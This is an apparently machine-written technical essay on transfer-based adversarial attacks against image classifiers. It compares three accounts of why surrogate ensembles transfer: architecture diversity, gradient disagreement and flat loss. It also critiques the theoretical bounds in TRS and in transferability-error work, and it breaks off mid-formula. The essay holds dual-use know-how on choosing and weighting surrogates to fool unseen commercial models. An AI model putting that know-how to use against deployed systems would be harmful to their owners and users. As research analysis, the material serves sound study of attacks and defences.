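# Which surrogate ensembles transfer best: architecture diversity, gradient disagreement or flat loss

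## What a surrogate ensemble is, and three accounts of why some transfer better

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A surrogate ensemble is a group of models that an attacker can inspect and uses together to build such an input, hoping it will also fool a model the attacker cannot inspect. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. In the standard example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda and added a pattern too faint for people to see, which changed the label given by the classifier GoogLeNet to "gibbon" (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014; photograph reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

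The pattern came from the model's gradient. A classifier's loss is a number that is high when its answer is far from the right one. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how fast the loss rises. Goodfellow and his co-authors moved every pixel by the same small step in the direction that raised the loss. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, sets it at 16/255, so no colour value can move by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

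An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer by raising the loss on the true label. A targeted attack is much harder. It aims for one particular wrong answer, the target label, by lowering the loss on that label.

All this needs the model's gradient, which the owner of a commercial system does not share. The attacker therefore computes gradients on another model, the surrogate, and tries the finished image on the unseen target model. If the target also misclassifies the image, the example has transferred. The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool a given model, but papers differ on what counts as fooling it. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer, including those on images that the model would have misclassified anyway. In their benchmark, even the weakest attacks have a success rate near 40% on one defended model, which looks more like ordinary errors than transfer.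 Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, count a transfer only if both models classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the adversarial one.

### From one surrogate to several

Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced ensembles to the study of transfer in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016, published at ICLR 2017). They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories: three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. On 100 images that all five classified correctly, untargeted examples built against a single network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples, built to make one network output a chosen label, made a different network output that label at most 4% of the time.

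Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They built each example against four of the five networks and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network assigned the chosen label to 46% of targeted examples when it was ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. Untargeted examples fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time. The researchers also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, which returned "sea seal" and "ocean" among its labels for a pug altered towards "sea lion". By their own subjective count, 18% of the targeted examples built against an ensemble drew labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those built against VGG-16 alone.

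These figures are not directly comparable with recent ones, which limit the change in each colour value to 16. That limit also keeps the root-mean-square change at or below 16, whereas the targeted ensemble examples had one of about 30. The results also cannot establish whether family resemblance helps transfer. Each ResNet had two siblings among its surrogates while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none, but five networks are too few to separate the effect of resemblance from differences in how hard each network is to fool. In the single-surrogate untargeted tests, the ResNets did not reliably transfer better to one another than the other networks did to them.

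With n surrogates, the attacker in the simplest version replaces the single loss with an average, the ensemble loss:

L_ens(x) = (1/n) · [L₁(x) + L₂(x) + … + Lₙ(x)]

Here Lᵢ(x) is the loss of surrogate i on the image x, and the attacker searches within the budget for the x whose average loss best serves the attack. The attacker can average the losses, as here, or average the models' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) and compute one loss from the result. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, credit them with averaging losses. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the three options and found that averaging logits worked best.

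The formula has the same form as the one used in ordinary training. In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights to fit a set of examples, then tests the model on examples not used in training. Here the attacker adjusts an image's pixels to fool a set of surrogate models, then tests the image on a target model outside that set. The image can overfit to the surrogates, just as a model can overfit to its training data. When Dong and colleagues built untargeted examples on Inception-v3 with one large step, 72.3% of them fooled Inception-v3 and 28.2% fooled the related Inception-v4. Using many small steps instead raised the first figure to 100% but lowered the second to 22.8%.

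*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the analogy. It defines population risk as the expected loss over all the models an attacker might face, and empirical risk as the average loss over the surrogates the attacker holds. A transferable example has a high population risk, but the attacker can calculate only the empirical risk.

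The analogy is weak in two ways. Training sets contain thousands or millions of examples, whereas the ensembles here have four to six members, because each added surrogate requires more computation. Learning theory also usually assumes that test data come from the same source as training data, but an attacker picks surrogates from whatever models are available for download, and these may not include any of the target's kind.

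### The models involved

Most of the classifiers in these experiments come from two architecture families. A convolutional network (CNN) slides the same small filters across the whole image. Its early layers pick up local features such as edges, and its later layers combine these into larger shapes. ResNet, VGG, Inception and GoogLeNet are CNNs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector. Its layers then apply self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer. Some transformers are closer to CNNs. Swin restricts attention to local windows, and Visformer includes convolutions.

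Models from any architecture family can be adversarially trained. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and include them with the correct labels, so that the model learns to resist them. This training can affect transfer more than the architecture does. Dong and colleagues added momentum to their attack and generated adversarial examples on Inception-v3. The examples fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 in 48.0% of cases, but an adversarially trained network of the same design in only 7.8%.

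### Three accounts, and where they part

Wang and colleagues tested a CNN-only ensemble against transformers, the case that divides the accounts most clearly. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, a standard momentum attack fooled the plain vision transformer 14.5% of the time and Swin 28.1%. With four CNNs as surrogates, the rates rose to 32.2% and 65.3%, so more CNNs evidently help even against another family. But the same images fooled each of the four surrogates more than 99% of the time, so the attack is still much less successful on the transformers. There are three ideas about how to close this gap.

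One idea is that an ensemble transfers better when it mixes architecture families. Four CNNs may share weaknesses that come from being CNNs, and an attack tuned to those weaknesses works poorly on a transformer. The comparison must be between ensembles of equal size and budget, since a larger ensemble could transfer better just because it has more models. The idea is wrong if mixed ensembles do no better on unseen models than single-family ones. An ensemble that includes a transformer may transfer to other transformers only because that member resembles them, so a convincing experiment would also test the mixed ensemble on a family that none of its members belongs to.

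A rival account holds that ensembles transfer better when their members' gradients point in different directions, because no single member's peculiarities can then dominate the search. Architecture matters only as one way to get dissimilar gradients, and different training might work as well. This account is wrong if ensembles with less similar gradients do not transfer better when all the members come from one architecture family and are about equally good surrogates.

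In the last account, transfer depends more on where the search ends than on which surrogates it uses. Suppose the target model's loss surface resembles the surrogates' but is slightly shifted. An adversarial example on a narrow peak of the ensemble loss then has a lower loss on the target, while one on a broad plateau keeps a high loss. Chen and colleagues combine this flatness with closeness to each surrogate's own optimum, and call the combination a common weakness. In their experiments, closeness helped most when some surrogate resembled the target model, while flatness helped whether or not one did. A CNN-only ensemble attacking a transformer therefore has to rely on flatness. The account is wrong if flatter examples from the same surrogates fool no more transformers than sharper ones do.

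Taken in pure form, the accounts give different forecasts for three changes to the four-CNN attack:

| Change to the attack | If mixed families matter | If dissimilar gradients matter | If flat shared optima matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one CNN with a transformer other than the target model | Success on transformers rises | It rises only as far as the members' gradients become less similar | It rises only if the search now ends on flatter ground |
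| Replace one CNN with another CNN whose gradients differ more | Little change | Success rises | Little change, unless the ground is flatter |
| Keep the four CNNs and search for a flatter point | Little change | Little change | Success rises |

Real experiments seldom change only one of these factors. Swapping in a transformer changes the architecture families, probably makes the gradients less similar, and reshapes the ensemble loss. A higher success rate afterwards is compatible with every column of the first row, unless the experimenters also measured the gradients and the flatness of the loss.

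### Similar to what, and flat where

Gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients, can be measured between a surrogate and the unseen target model (surrogate-to-target) or between two surrogates in the ensemble (member-to-member). *TRS* gives a lower bound on transfer that rises with surrogate-to-target similarity. It also trains a defending ensemble whose members have dissimilar gradients, so that an example built against one member does not transfer to the rest. Any member of that ensemble can serve as a surrogate for another, so the two similarities are the same. For an attacker they differ, because the target is outside the ensemble. Yao and colleagues summarise this line of theory as suggesting that "less loss gradient similarity" improves transfer, without making clear which similarity they mean. Their summary contradicts the bound if they mean surrogate-to-target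 similarity, and the bound does not address member-to-member similarity.

A small calculation shows how both kinds can matter at once. Suppose four surrogates have gradients of equal length, each at cosine s to the target model's gradient and at cosine c to one another. Their average gradient has cosine s / √((1 + 3c)/4) to the target model's. With s at 0.1, four identical surrogates (c = 1) give 0.1, the same as one alone, and four mutually orthogonal ones (c = 0) give 0.2. So disagreement among members helps if s stays the same. If the orthogonal members were also less aligned with the target model, with s at 0.05, their average would give only 0.1.

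Liu and colleagues measured gradient cosines close to 0 between all their networks, but member-to-member similarity may still have room to fall. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of around 0.003, so a value that looks like zero can still be well above chance. Networks with nearly orthogonal gradients can also make the same mistakes. When Liu and colleagues pushed a picture of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as "orange".

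The term "diversity" is also confusing, because Yao and colleagues define it by prediction variance, the spread of the models' outputs on the same adversarial example. Two models can give the same output on that example but have quite different gradients. Some attacks, including Chen and colleagues', steer towards points where the surrogates' gradients agree. This is consistent with the case for dissimilar members, because an attacker can choose models that differ in general and then look for a point where their gradients agree.

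Smoothness measures how slowly a whole model's input gradient changes from one input to another, and a smaller value of the constant beta means a smoother model. Flatness at the point found describes only the loss immediately around one adversarial example. Neither guarantees the other. A loss that is exactly linear in the input has a beta of zero but can still slope steeply, and a model that is rough over most of its inputs may have a flat patch for the search to find.

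Flatness in a model's weights is a separate property, which describes how little the training loss changes when the weights are perturbed and the images are held fixed. Sharpness-aware minimisation began as a way to train models towards such weights. Chen and colleagues adapted it to change pixels while the models stay frozen, so the name now covers searches in both weight space and input space. Wang and colleagues' review includes methods of both sorts. RAP, PGN and MEF search for flat regions around the adversarial example. LGV keeps training one network at a high learning rate and uses models collected along the way as surrogates, which exploits a wide region of good weights. A success for LGV is therefore evidence about how to obtain surrogates, but it does not show whether the images they produce lie in flat regions of input space.

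## Theory for one surrogate and one target: gradient similarity and smoothness

*TRS* gives the usual theoretical argument that transfer depends on gradient similarity and smoothness. It bounds the probability that an adversarial example transfers from one surrogate, F, to one target, G. Researchers still cite the two factors as standard explanations, for example in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). The bounds need stricter definitions than the informal ones given so far.

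Write L_F(x, y) for F's loss on image x and label y, and ∇L_F(x, y) for its gradient with respect to the image. F is β-smooth if, for every pair of images x₁ and x₂ and every label y,

‖∇L_F(x₁, y) − ∇L_F(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

So the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance between the images. The theorems assume that the same β holds for both models. Strictly, many real networks have no finite β. ResNet and VGG use ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the gradient jumps when a change in the image moves a ReLU's input across zero.

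The lower gradient similarity, S_low, is the smallest cosine between ∇L_F(x, y) and ∇L_G(x, y) over all images and labels. The upper gradient similarity, S_high, is the largest. Both are extremes rather than averages, so S_low is −1 if the two gradients point in opposite directions for even one image and label, however well they agree elsewhere.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is also defined differently here: it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation rather than the change in each colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 24.

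### The lower bound

Suppose a targeted attack makes F output the target label y_t on at least a share 1 − α of images. Let η_F and η_G be the models' error rates on clean images. Theorem 1 of *TRS* then gives

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S_low)

The strict definition of transfer given earlier applies, except that both models must now output y_t on the adversarial example. With x′ for the adversarial example built from x, the two remaining symbols are

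c_F = max over x of [min_y L_F(x′, y) − L_F(x, y_t) + βε²/2] / ‖∇L_F(x, y_t)‖

c_G = min over x of [min_y L_G(x′, y) − L_G(x, y_t) − βε²/2] / ‖∇L_G(x, y_t)‖

Both are distances. The numerator is roughly the change in the target label's loss needed to make it the lowest of any label's. Dividing by the length of the gradient converts this change into the distance the image has to move along the gradient. The distance is usually negative because the target label's loss has to fall.

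The proof starts with the four ways transfer can fail: F misclassifies the clean image, G misclassifies it, the attack fails on F, or the attack fails on G. The probability of transfer is at least 1 minus the sum of these four probabilities, and only the last is unknown.

A Taylor expansion then replaces the loss on the adversarial image with the loss on the clean image, plus a gradient term, plus an error of at most βε²/2. Let δ be the perturbation and u_F the unit vector along ∇L_F(x, y_t). Then δ·u_F is how far the perturbation moves the image up F's gradient, which should be negative for a targeted attack. The expansion shows that the attack can fail on G only if δ·u_G is above c_G. Since the attack seldom fails on F, δ·u_F is above c_F for at most a share α of images.

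The cosine connects the two models. Two unit vectors with cosine S are √(2 − 2S) apart, so a perturbation of length ε satisfies

δ·u_G ≤ δ·u_F + ε√(2 − 2S)

This means that the limit on δ·u_F, plus the extra term, also limits δ·u_G, and so caps the average of δ·u_G. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean m exceeds a threshold t with probability at most m/t. Applying this to δ·u_G + ε with threshold c_G + ε gives the fractions in the theorem and completes the proof.

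The factor √(2 − 2S) is a heavy penalty, at 1.41 for a cosine of 0, 1.00 for 0.5 and 0.45 for 0.9. If a perturbation runs straight down F's gradient, so that δ·u_F = −ε, then at a cosine of 0.9 the inequality guarantees a movement of 0.55ε down G's gradient, but the actual movement is 0.9ε. At a cosine of 0.5 it guarantees no movement, but the actual movement is 0.5ε. The inequality has to cover the worst possible perturbation direction, which real attacks do not choose.

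This step therefore gives no reason to expect transfer when the cosine between the gradients is near 0. The argument doesn't explain why untargeted examples often transferred between Liu and colleagues' networks, whose gradients were nearly orthogonal.

### A guarantee that never rises above zero

With a perfect attack (α = 0) and models that make no errors on clean images, the theorem reduces to

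Pr(transfer) ≥ (c_G − c_F − ε√(2 − 2S_low)) / (c_G + ε)

Consider the easiest case for transfer, where F and G are the same model and the loss is linear in the image. The two gradients are identical, so S_low = 1 and the square root is zero. The loss has no curvature, so β = 0. Every example that fools F also fools G, so the true probability of transfer is 1. But c_F and c_G are the maximum and minimum of the same quantity over images. The numerator is the minimum minus the maximum, which is zero if all images are equally hard to attack and negative otherwise. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the transfer probability is at least zero.

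The trouble is not confined to that example. Take any image on which the attack fools F. The inequalities in the proof give

c_G ≤ δ·u_G ≤ δ·u_F + ε√(2 − 2S_low) ≤ c_F + ε√(2 − 2S_low)

The left-hand step holds because the lowest loss on the adversarial image cannot exceed the target label's loss on it, which the Taylor expansion caps. The middle step is the cosine inequality. The right-hand step holds because F outputs the target label, so that label's loss is the lowest. Together they show that the numerator of the reduced bound is never positive, for any two models. Allowing for errors and failed attacks makes matters worse, since the right side of the full theorem is then at most −(α + η_F + η_G). (All this assumes that c_G + ε is positive, which Markov's inequality needs anyway.)

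So the theorem is true but uninformative, because a probability can never be negative anyway. The proof loses the information when it replaces "the attack fails on G" with "δ·u_G is above c_G". By the left-hand step, δ·u_G is at least c_G on every image, so the replacement event always happens except when the two are equal.

This weakens the inference that *TRS* draws from the formula. The paper rewrites the bound as C − k√(1 − S_low), takes C and k to be positive constants, and concludes that transfer and gradient similarity increase together. The bound does rise with S_low, but a rise from −0.8 to −0.3 guarantees nothing about transfer, and C cannot be positive for two models with identical gradients. c_G also involves both models, although the paper states that only S_low does. It contains G's loss on adversarial examples built against F, so it changes whenever the surrogate does.

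A statement about single images survives. G is sure to output the target label on x′ if

δ·u_F + ε√(2 − 2S) < [min over y ≠ y_t of L_G(x′, y) − L_G(x, y_t) − βε²/2] / ‖∇L_G(x, y_t)‖

where S is the cosine at that image. The minimum now leaves out the target label, so the condition can hold. It requires the attack to push further down the surrogate's gradient than G alone would need, with a reserve that covers the disagreement between the gradients and the curvature of G's loss. That supports the intuition behind the theorem, but it gives no success rate unless one knows how often real attacks have such a reserve.

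### The upper bound

Theorem 2 puts a ceiling on transfer, which is what a defender wants. Let B be the greatest length of either model's gradient on any image and label. Let ξ_F and ξ_G be the models' average losses on clean images with the true label, and let L_min be the lowest loss that either model gives the target label on any image. Then

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [L_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_high)/2)) − βε²]

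provided the denominator is positive.

The argument depends on the fact that one perturbation cannot follow two different gradients at once. The best compromise is halfway between them, with a cosine of √((1 + S)/2) to each, or 0.71 if they are orthogonal. So on at least one of the two models, the perturbation raises the true label's loss by at most εB times this cosine, plus a curvature term. It lowers the target label's loss by at most εB, plus the same term. The attack can then succeed on that model only if the true label's loss was already high on the clean image. Markov's inequality limits how often that happens, given the average clean loss.

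The condition on the denominator limits the theorem to small perturbations. The curvature term grows with the square of ε, so at the Euclidean length of 24 mentioned above, a β of only 0.01 makes βε² about 6. For comparison, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9 for every label.

L_min is also a problem because the theorem takes the minimum over all images, including real pictures of the target label, on which any accurate model gives that label a loss near zero. Read literally, the condition then fails for practically every accurate model. The untargeted version in the appendix of *TRS* avoids this by counting only wrong labels, and the targeted theorem could do the same. Even then, one confident mistake by either model on one clean image brings L_min close to zero.

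Suppose the condition holds. Gradient similarity enters through the term 1 + √((1 + S_high)/2), which is 2 for identical gradients and 1.71 for orthogonal ones, so going from identical to orthogonal gradients reduces the term by only about 15%. The probability of transfer also has a simpler upper bound that doesn't depend on G. An attack that fools F must close the gap between the two labels' losses, and it can move each loss by at most εB. By Markov's inequality, the attack fools F with probability at most ξ_F / (L_min − 2εB). This also bounds the probability of transfer, because an example must fool F to transfer.

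The table compares the ceilings for an invented pair of models with L_min = 5, an average clean loss of 0.1 each and no curvature.

| εB | Theorem 2, identical gradients | Theorem 2, orthogonal gradients | Ceiling from F alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| 2.4 | 100% | 22% | 50% |
| 2.6 | none | 36% | none |

For small perturbations, the ceiling from F alone is the lowest. Transfer is rare there because the attack rarely fools the surrogate, and comparing gradients adds nothing. Orthogonal gradients matter only in a range of larger perturbations, where the attack could fool either model separately but cannot easily fool both. In that range, the upper bound, unlike the lower bound, shows that dissimilar gradients restrict transfer. But the attacks that fool their own surrogates more than 99% of the time are well outside any range where the ceiling from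 F alone is low.

### Why smoothness enters at all

How well the gradient at an image describes the loss a distance ε away depends on how quickly the gradient changes, which β limits. *TRS* gives an example of two classifiers whose decision boundaries zigzag across each other. Their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere, but the boundaries can be arbitrarily close together, so an image pushed across one will usually cross the other too. Two smooth models cannot behave like this, because each model's gradient must stay nearly the same for some distance around an image.

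A smaller β lowers c_F and raises c_G, both of which raise the lower bound. It also lowers the upper bound by enlarging its denominator. *TRS* argues that gradient similarity determines transfer more tightly when the interval between the bounds is narrower, so a defender should train smooth models with dissimilar gradients. By the same reasoning, an attacker should choose a smooth surrogate whose gradients resemble the target model's.

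Only the upper bound narrows the gap, since the lower bound stays at or below zero for any β. The upper bound still supports the advice to defenders within its range. The advice to attackers depends on the single-image condition, under which an attack needs less reserve when curvature is lower.

A low β alone is not enough, either. Halving a model's loss function halves β and the gradients but leaves the model's answers and adversarial examples unchanged. All the thresholds in the theorems also stay the same, because they divide curvature by gradient length. A comparison of two surrogates should therefore use the ratio of curvature to gradient length. Training that smooths a model usually changes both.

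*DRIFT* (2025), a defence that places different filters in front of one model, also assumes smooth losses and bounded gradients but measures similarity by the squared cosine. Squaring gives opposite gradients the same score as identical ones, although in the lower bound of *TRS* opposite gradients are the worst case for transfer, with a factor of 2 where identical gradients have 0. A defender has a reason to ignore the sign, since rewarding opposite gradients would push the models to contradict each other. *TRS* itself therefore trains its models with the absolute value of the cosine.

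### Separate smoothness for the surrogate and the target model

An attacker chooses the surrogate but cannot influence the target model. A shared β suits this situation badly because it must be at least as large as the rougher model requires. If the target is the rougher model, smoothing the surrogate does not change the bound's β.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, gave each model its own figure. They measured smoothness by the dominant eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. This is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. Write σ_F and σ_G for the largest such values over the data. For an untargeted attack that fools F on at least a share 1 − α of images, their proof gives

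Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S_D)

Here γ_F and γ_G are the error rates on clean images, and S_D is the smallest cosine over the data, not over every conceivable image. The thresholds now concern the true label y, whose loss the attack wants to raise:

c_F = min over the data of [min over y′ ≠ y of L_F(x′, y′) − L_F(x, y) − σ_F ε²/2] / ‖∇L_F(x, y)‖

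c_G = max over the data of [min over y′ ≠ y of L_G(x′, y′) − L_G(x, y) + σ_G ε²/2] / ‖∇L_G(x, y)‖

The formula matches the untargeted theorem in the appendix of *TRS* except that σ_F and σ_G replace β. A smoother surrogate now lowers σ_F, which raises c_F and therefore the bound, and the target model's curvature does not enter this calculation. Zhang and colleagues used this to frame a trade-off that *TRS* could not express from the attacker's side. They observed that adversarially trained surrogates became smoother while their gradients grew less similar to those of the target models.

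The separate figures do not make the bound much more informative. With a perfect attack and no clean errors, it becomes

Pr(transfer) ≥ (c_F − c_G − ε√(2 − 2S_D)) / (ε − c_G)

This bound can be positive only if c_F exceeds c_G. Since c_F is a minimum and c_G a maximum, the surrogate F must be harder to fool on its easiest image than the target G is on its hardest. Two identical models never meet this condition. The chain of inequalities used for the targeted theorem also applies here and shows that a single example that fools F but not G makes the bound negative.

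Suppose F always needs a movement of at least 0.5ε along its gradient, while G never needs more than 0.1ε. The bound then guarantees a success rate of 44% if the gradients coincide, 9% if their lowest cosine is 0.95, and nothing if it is 0.9. The true rate is 100% in the first two cases.

The local measure of curvature is tighter than a global β, as Zhang and colleagues say, and can be estimated from a sample of images, but it can miss curvature that affects the bound. The Taylor expansion needs the curvature at a point between the clean and adversarial images, and that point need not resemble any image in the data. A loss can be nearly linear at every clean image and bend sharply a short distance away. This happens in ReLU networks, because the second derivatives at a clean image do not reflect a kink further along. The measured σ_F is still a reasonable description of a surrogate, but the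 bound holds rigorously only if σ_F and σ_G also cover the whole path of the perturbation.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) makes the corresponding change to the upper bound, using separate values for each model's smoothness and gradient length. This helps a defender, who can adjust how the target model is trained but cannot control the attacker's surrogate.

### Bounds that do not compare gradients

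*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer success for two-class problems that doesn't involve gradients. An attack is ρ-conservative if the distributions of its adversarial examples and of clean images differ by at most ρ in total variation, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between them. If F and G each misclassify at most a share r of clean images, they disagree on at most a share 2r + ρ of the adversarial examples from such an attack. If the attack fails on F with probability α, it therefore fails on G with probability at most α + 2r + ρ. For example, if r is 5% and ρ is 10%, an attack that always succeeds on F succeeds on G at least 80% of the time.

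This bound can be informative only if adversarial examples are statistically hard to tell from clean images, which is a much stronger condition than looking the same to people. Zhang and colleagues describe a long-held view that adversarial examples lie off the low-dimensional surface that contains clean images, but they also cite work that finds some adversarial examples on it. If all adversarial examples lie off this surface, ρ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

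*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a paper on adversarial image generation, replaces the single target model with a distribution of possible ones. Its targeted attack succeeds on a model if a discrepancy term for that model stays below γ²/2, where γ is the margin by which the target label would ideally win. By Markov's inequality, the success rate over the distribution is at least 1 − 2κ/γ², where κ is an upper bound on the average discrepancy. This guarantee is positive whenever γ² exceeds 2κ, whereas the pairwise theorem's bound is vacuous. But κ is an assumption about models that the attacker has not seen.

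### What a pair cannot show about an ensemble

We can apply a pairwise bound to an ensemble by treating the ensemble's average loss as the loss of a single surrogate. If each member's loss is β-smooth, so is the average. The gradient similarity in the bound is the cosine between the members' average gradient and the target model's gradient. In the earlier example of four members whose gradients were mutually orthogonal and equally aligned with the target's, averaging doubled that cosine.

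Those four gradients also partly cancel, so their average is half as long as each one. Since the thresholds divide curvature by gradient length, the curvature term can be up to twice as large as it would be for one member. Disagreement among the members can therefore improve one term of the bound while worsening another, and the net effect depends on a target model that the attacker cannot inspect. The pairwise theorems have no separate term for similarity between members, so they do not show whether the members of an ensemble should resemble one another.

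## Theory for many surrogates: diversity, number and complexity

An attack on several surrogates follows the average of their gradients, so this section starts with the geometry of that average. The numbers in this first part are calculated from invented gradients, not measured.

The formula given earlier for four surrogates extends to any number. If n gradients of length 1 each have cosine s to the target model's gradient and cosine r to one another, their average has length √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n) and a component s along the target model's gradient. Dividing the component by the length gives

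cosine with the target model's gradient = s · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

With s = 0.1 and four surrogates, the cosine is 0.13 for r = 0.5 and 0.18 for r = 0.1. As n grows, it approaches s/√r, which is 0.14 for r = 0.5 and 0.32 for r = 0.1. Four surrogates with r = 0.5 therefore reach about 90% of the limit for that r.

As r falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the average's cosine with each surrogate's own gradient also falls, from 0.79 to 0.57. This cosine and the average's cosine with the target's gradient always multiply to s, so a step that is better aimed at the target model makes less progress on the surrogates. An attack with many steps can usually tolerate this. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019), which studies defence, points out that a step along the average direction still works against two models with orthogonal gradients. It therefore proposes training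 models whose gradients point in opposite directions.

Averaging can also dilute a good surrogate. If one surrogate's gradient has cosine 0.4 with the target model's gradient, three others have cosine 0.1, and r = 0.1, their average has cosine 0.31, which is worse than the first surrogate alone. Even if all four gradients were mutually orthogonal, the average would reach only 0.35. The best possible weighting at r = 0.1 gives the strong surrogate 7.5 times the weight of each of the others and reaches 0.41. Wang and colleagues also call equal weighting suboptimal, but an attacker cannot calculate the best weights because they depend on the target model's gradient. Real gradients also differ in length, so averaging the losses gives more weight to the surrogate with the steepest loss, whether or not it resembles the target model.

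Some attackers choose surrogates by r alone, ignoring s. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) starts with the two object detectors whose gradients have the lowest cosine, then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest cosine with those already chosen is lowest. Suppose three surrogates have s = r = 0.1, and a fourth has a gradient orthogonal to theirs and to the target model's. Under this rule, an attacker would choose the fourth over any candidate whose cosine with each of the three is 0.1, but adding it would lower the average gradient's cosine with the target model's gradient from 0.16 to 0.14.

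### Transferability error

Yao and colleagues treat the choice of surrogates as a sampling problem. Training draws a model's parameters from some distribution. The N surrogates are draws from it, and so is the target model. Write L_P for the population risk, taken over this distribution, and L_E for the empirical risk. If x* is the image within the budget that has the highest population risk, the transferability error of the image x that the attack finds is

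TE(x) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x)

The error is never negative, and it is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E on any image. The proof is short. The attack chooses x to maximise the empirical risk, so L_E(x) is at least L_E(x*), and therefore

TE(x) ≤ [L_P(x*) − L_E(x*)] + [L_E(x) − L_P(x)]

Each bracket is the gap between the two risks at a single image. If the surrogates' average loss is close to the population's on every image, the best image against the surrogates is also nearly the best against the population.

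The argument assumes that the search finds the maximum of the ensemble loss, which a few gradient steps do not guarantee. A small error also does not imply successful transfer, because it measures only how far the image falls short of the best available one. For example, when epsilon is zero, x and x* are both the clean image, so the error is zero.

### Vulnerability and prediction variance

For a two-class problem with labels −1 and 1, let f be a model's output on x, f̄ its mean over the population, and (f − y)² the loss. The usual split of a mean square into a squared mean and a variance then gives

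TE(x) = L_P(x*) − (f̄ − y)² − Var(f)

Yao and colleagues call the second term vulnerability and the third diversity. Vulnerability is the loss of the averaged model, and diversity is the prediction variance. They prove a similar split of the empirical risk for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the cross-entropy loss when there is one correct label.

The equation does not support the conclusion they draw from it, that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. Its variance is taken over the whole population of models, and the surrogates affect its three terms only through the image that the search finds. The advice would follow if diverse surrogates led the search to images with a higher population risk, but the theorem does not address whether they do. An appendix gives a version with the surrogates' own variance, but that version splits the ensemble loss,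 which the attacker is already maximising, and does not involve any unseen model.

A larger variance also doesn't mean that more models are fooled. Suppose the correct label is 1 and two models both output −1. Both are wrong, and their average loss is 4. If they output −3 and 1 instead, the vulnerability stays at 4 and the variance rises from 0 to 4. The average loss doubles to 8, even though the second model is now right. If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is highest when every model outputs −1, which makes the variance zero. The authors recognise that an attacker cannot maximise vulnerability and variance at once, and call this the vulnerability–diversity trade-off.

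### Number and complexity

To bound the gap between the two risks, Yao and colleagues adapt Rademacher complexity, a measure from learning theory of how easily a class of models can fit random labels. Here the images do the fitting:

R_N = E[ max over images of (1/N) · (σ₁ℓ₁ + σ₂ℓ₂ + … + σ_Nℓ_N) ]

ℓᵢ is the loss of surrogate i on the image, and each σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For every pattern of signs, the maximum looks for an image with a high loss on the surrogates marked 1 and a low loss on those marked −1. If such images exist for most patterns, an image can easily overfit to particular surrogates.

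For fully connected networks (MLPs) with l layers, the paper proves that

R_N ≤ (√(2l · ln 2) + 1) · B · T / √N

B is the largest norm of any input. T is the product, over the layers, of the largest weight norm that any surrogate has in that layer. In linear models, the square root arises because N weight vectors with random signs partly cancel, so their sum grows like √N instead of N. Quadrupling the number of surrogates halves the bound, unless a new surrogate has larger weights that raise T.

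The bound is very loose. With two layers, B = 10, T = 25 and 18 surrogates, it is about 157, whereas R_N cannot exceed 0.5 for a loss between 0 and 1.

The 1/√N rate holds even for N copies of the same model, which attack no better than one copy. If the loss runs from 0 to β, four copies have a complexity of at most 0.19β. Four models that images can fool in any combination have a complexity of 0.5β, as would forty such models. The complexity term is therefore lower when surrogates are alike. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a tension between low complexity and diversity, which they attribute to simpler models having less room to differ.

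### What the main bound measures

The penalty for copies has to come from the other term of the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

TE(x) ≤ 4R_N + √( (18γβ²/N) · ln(2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ) )

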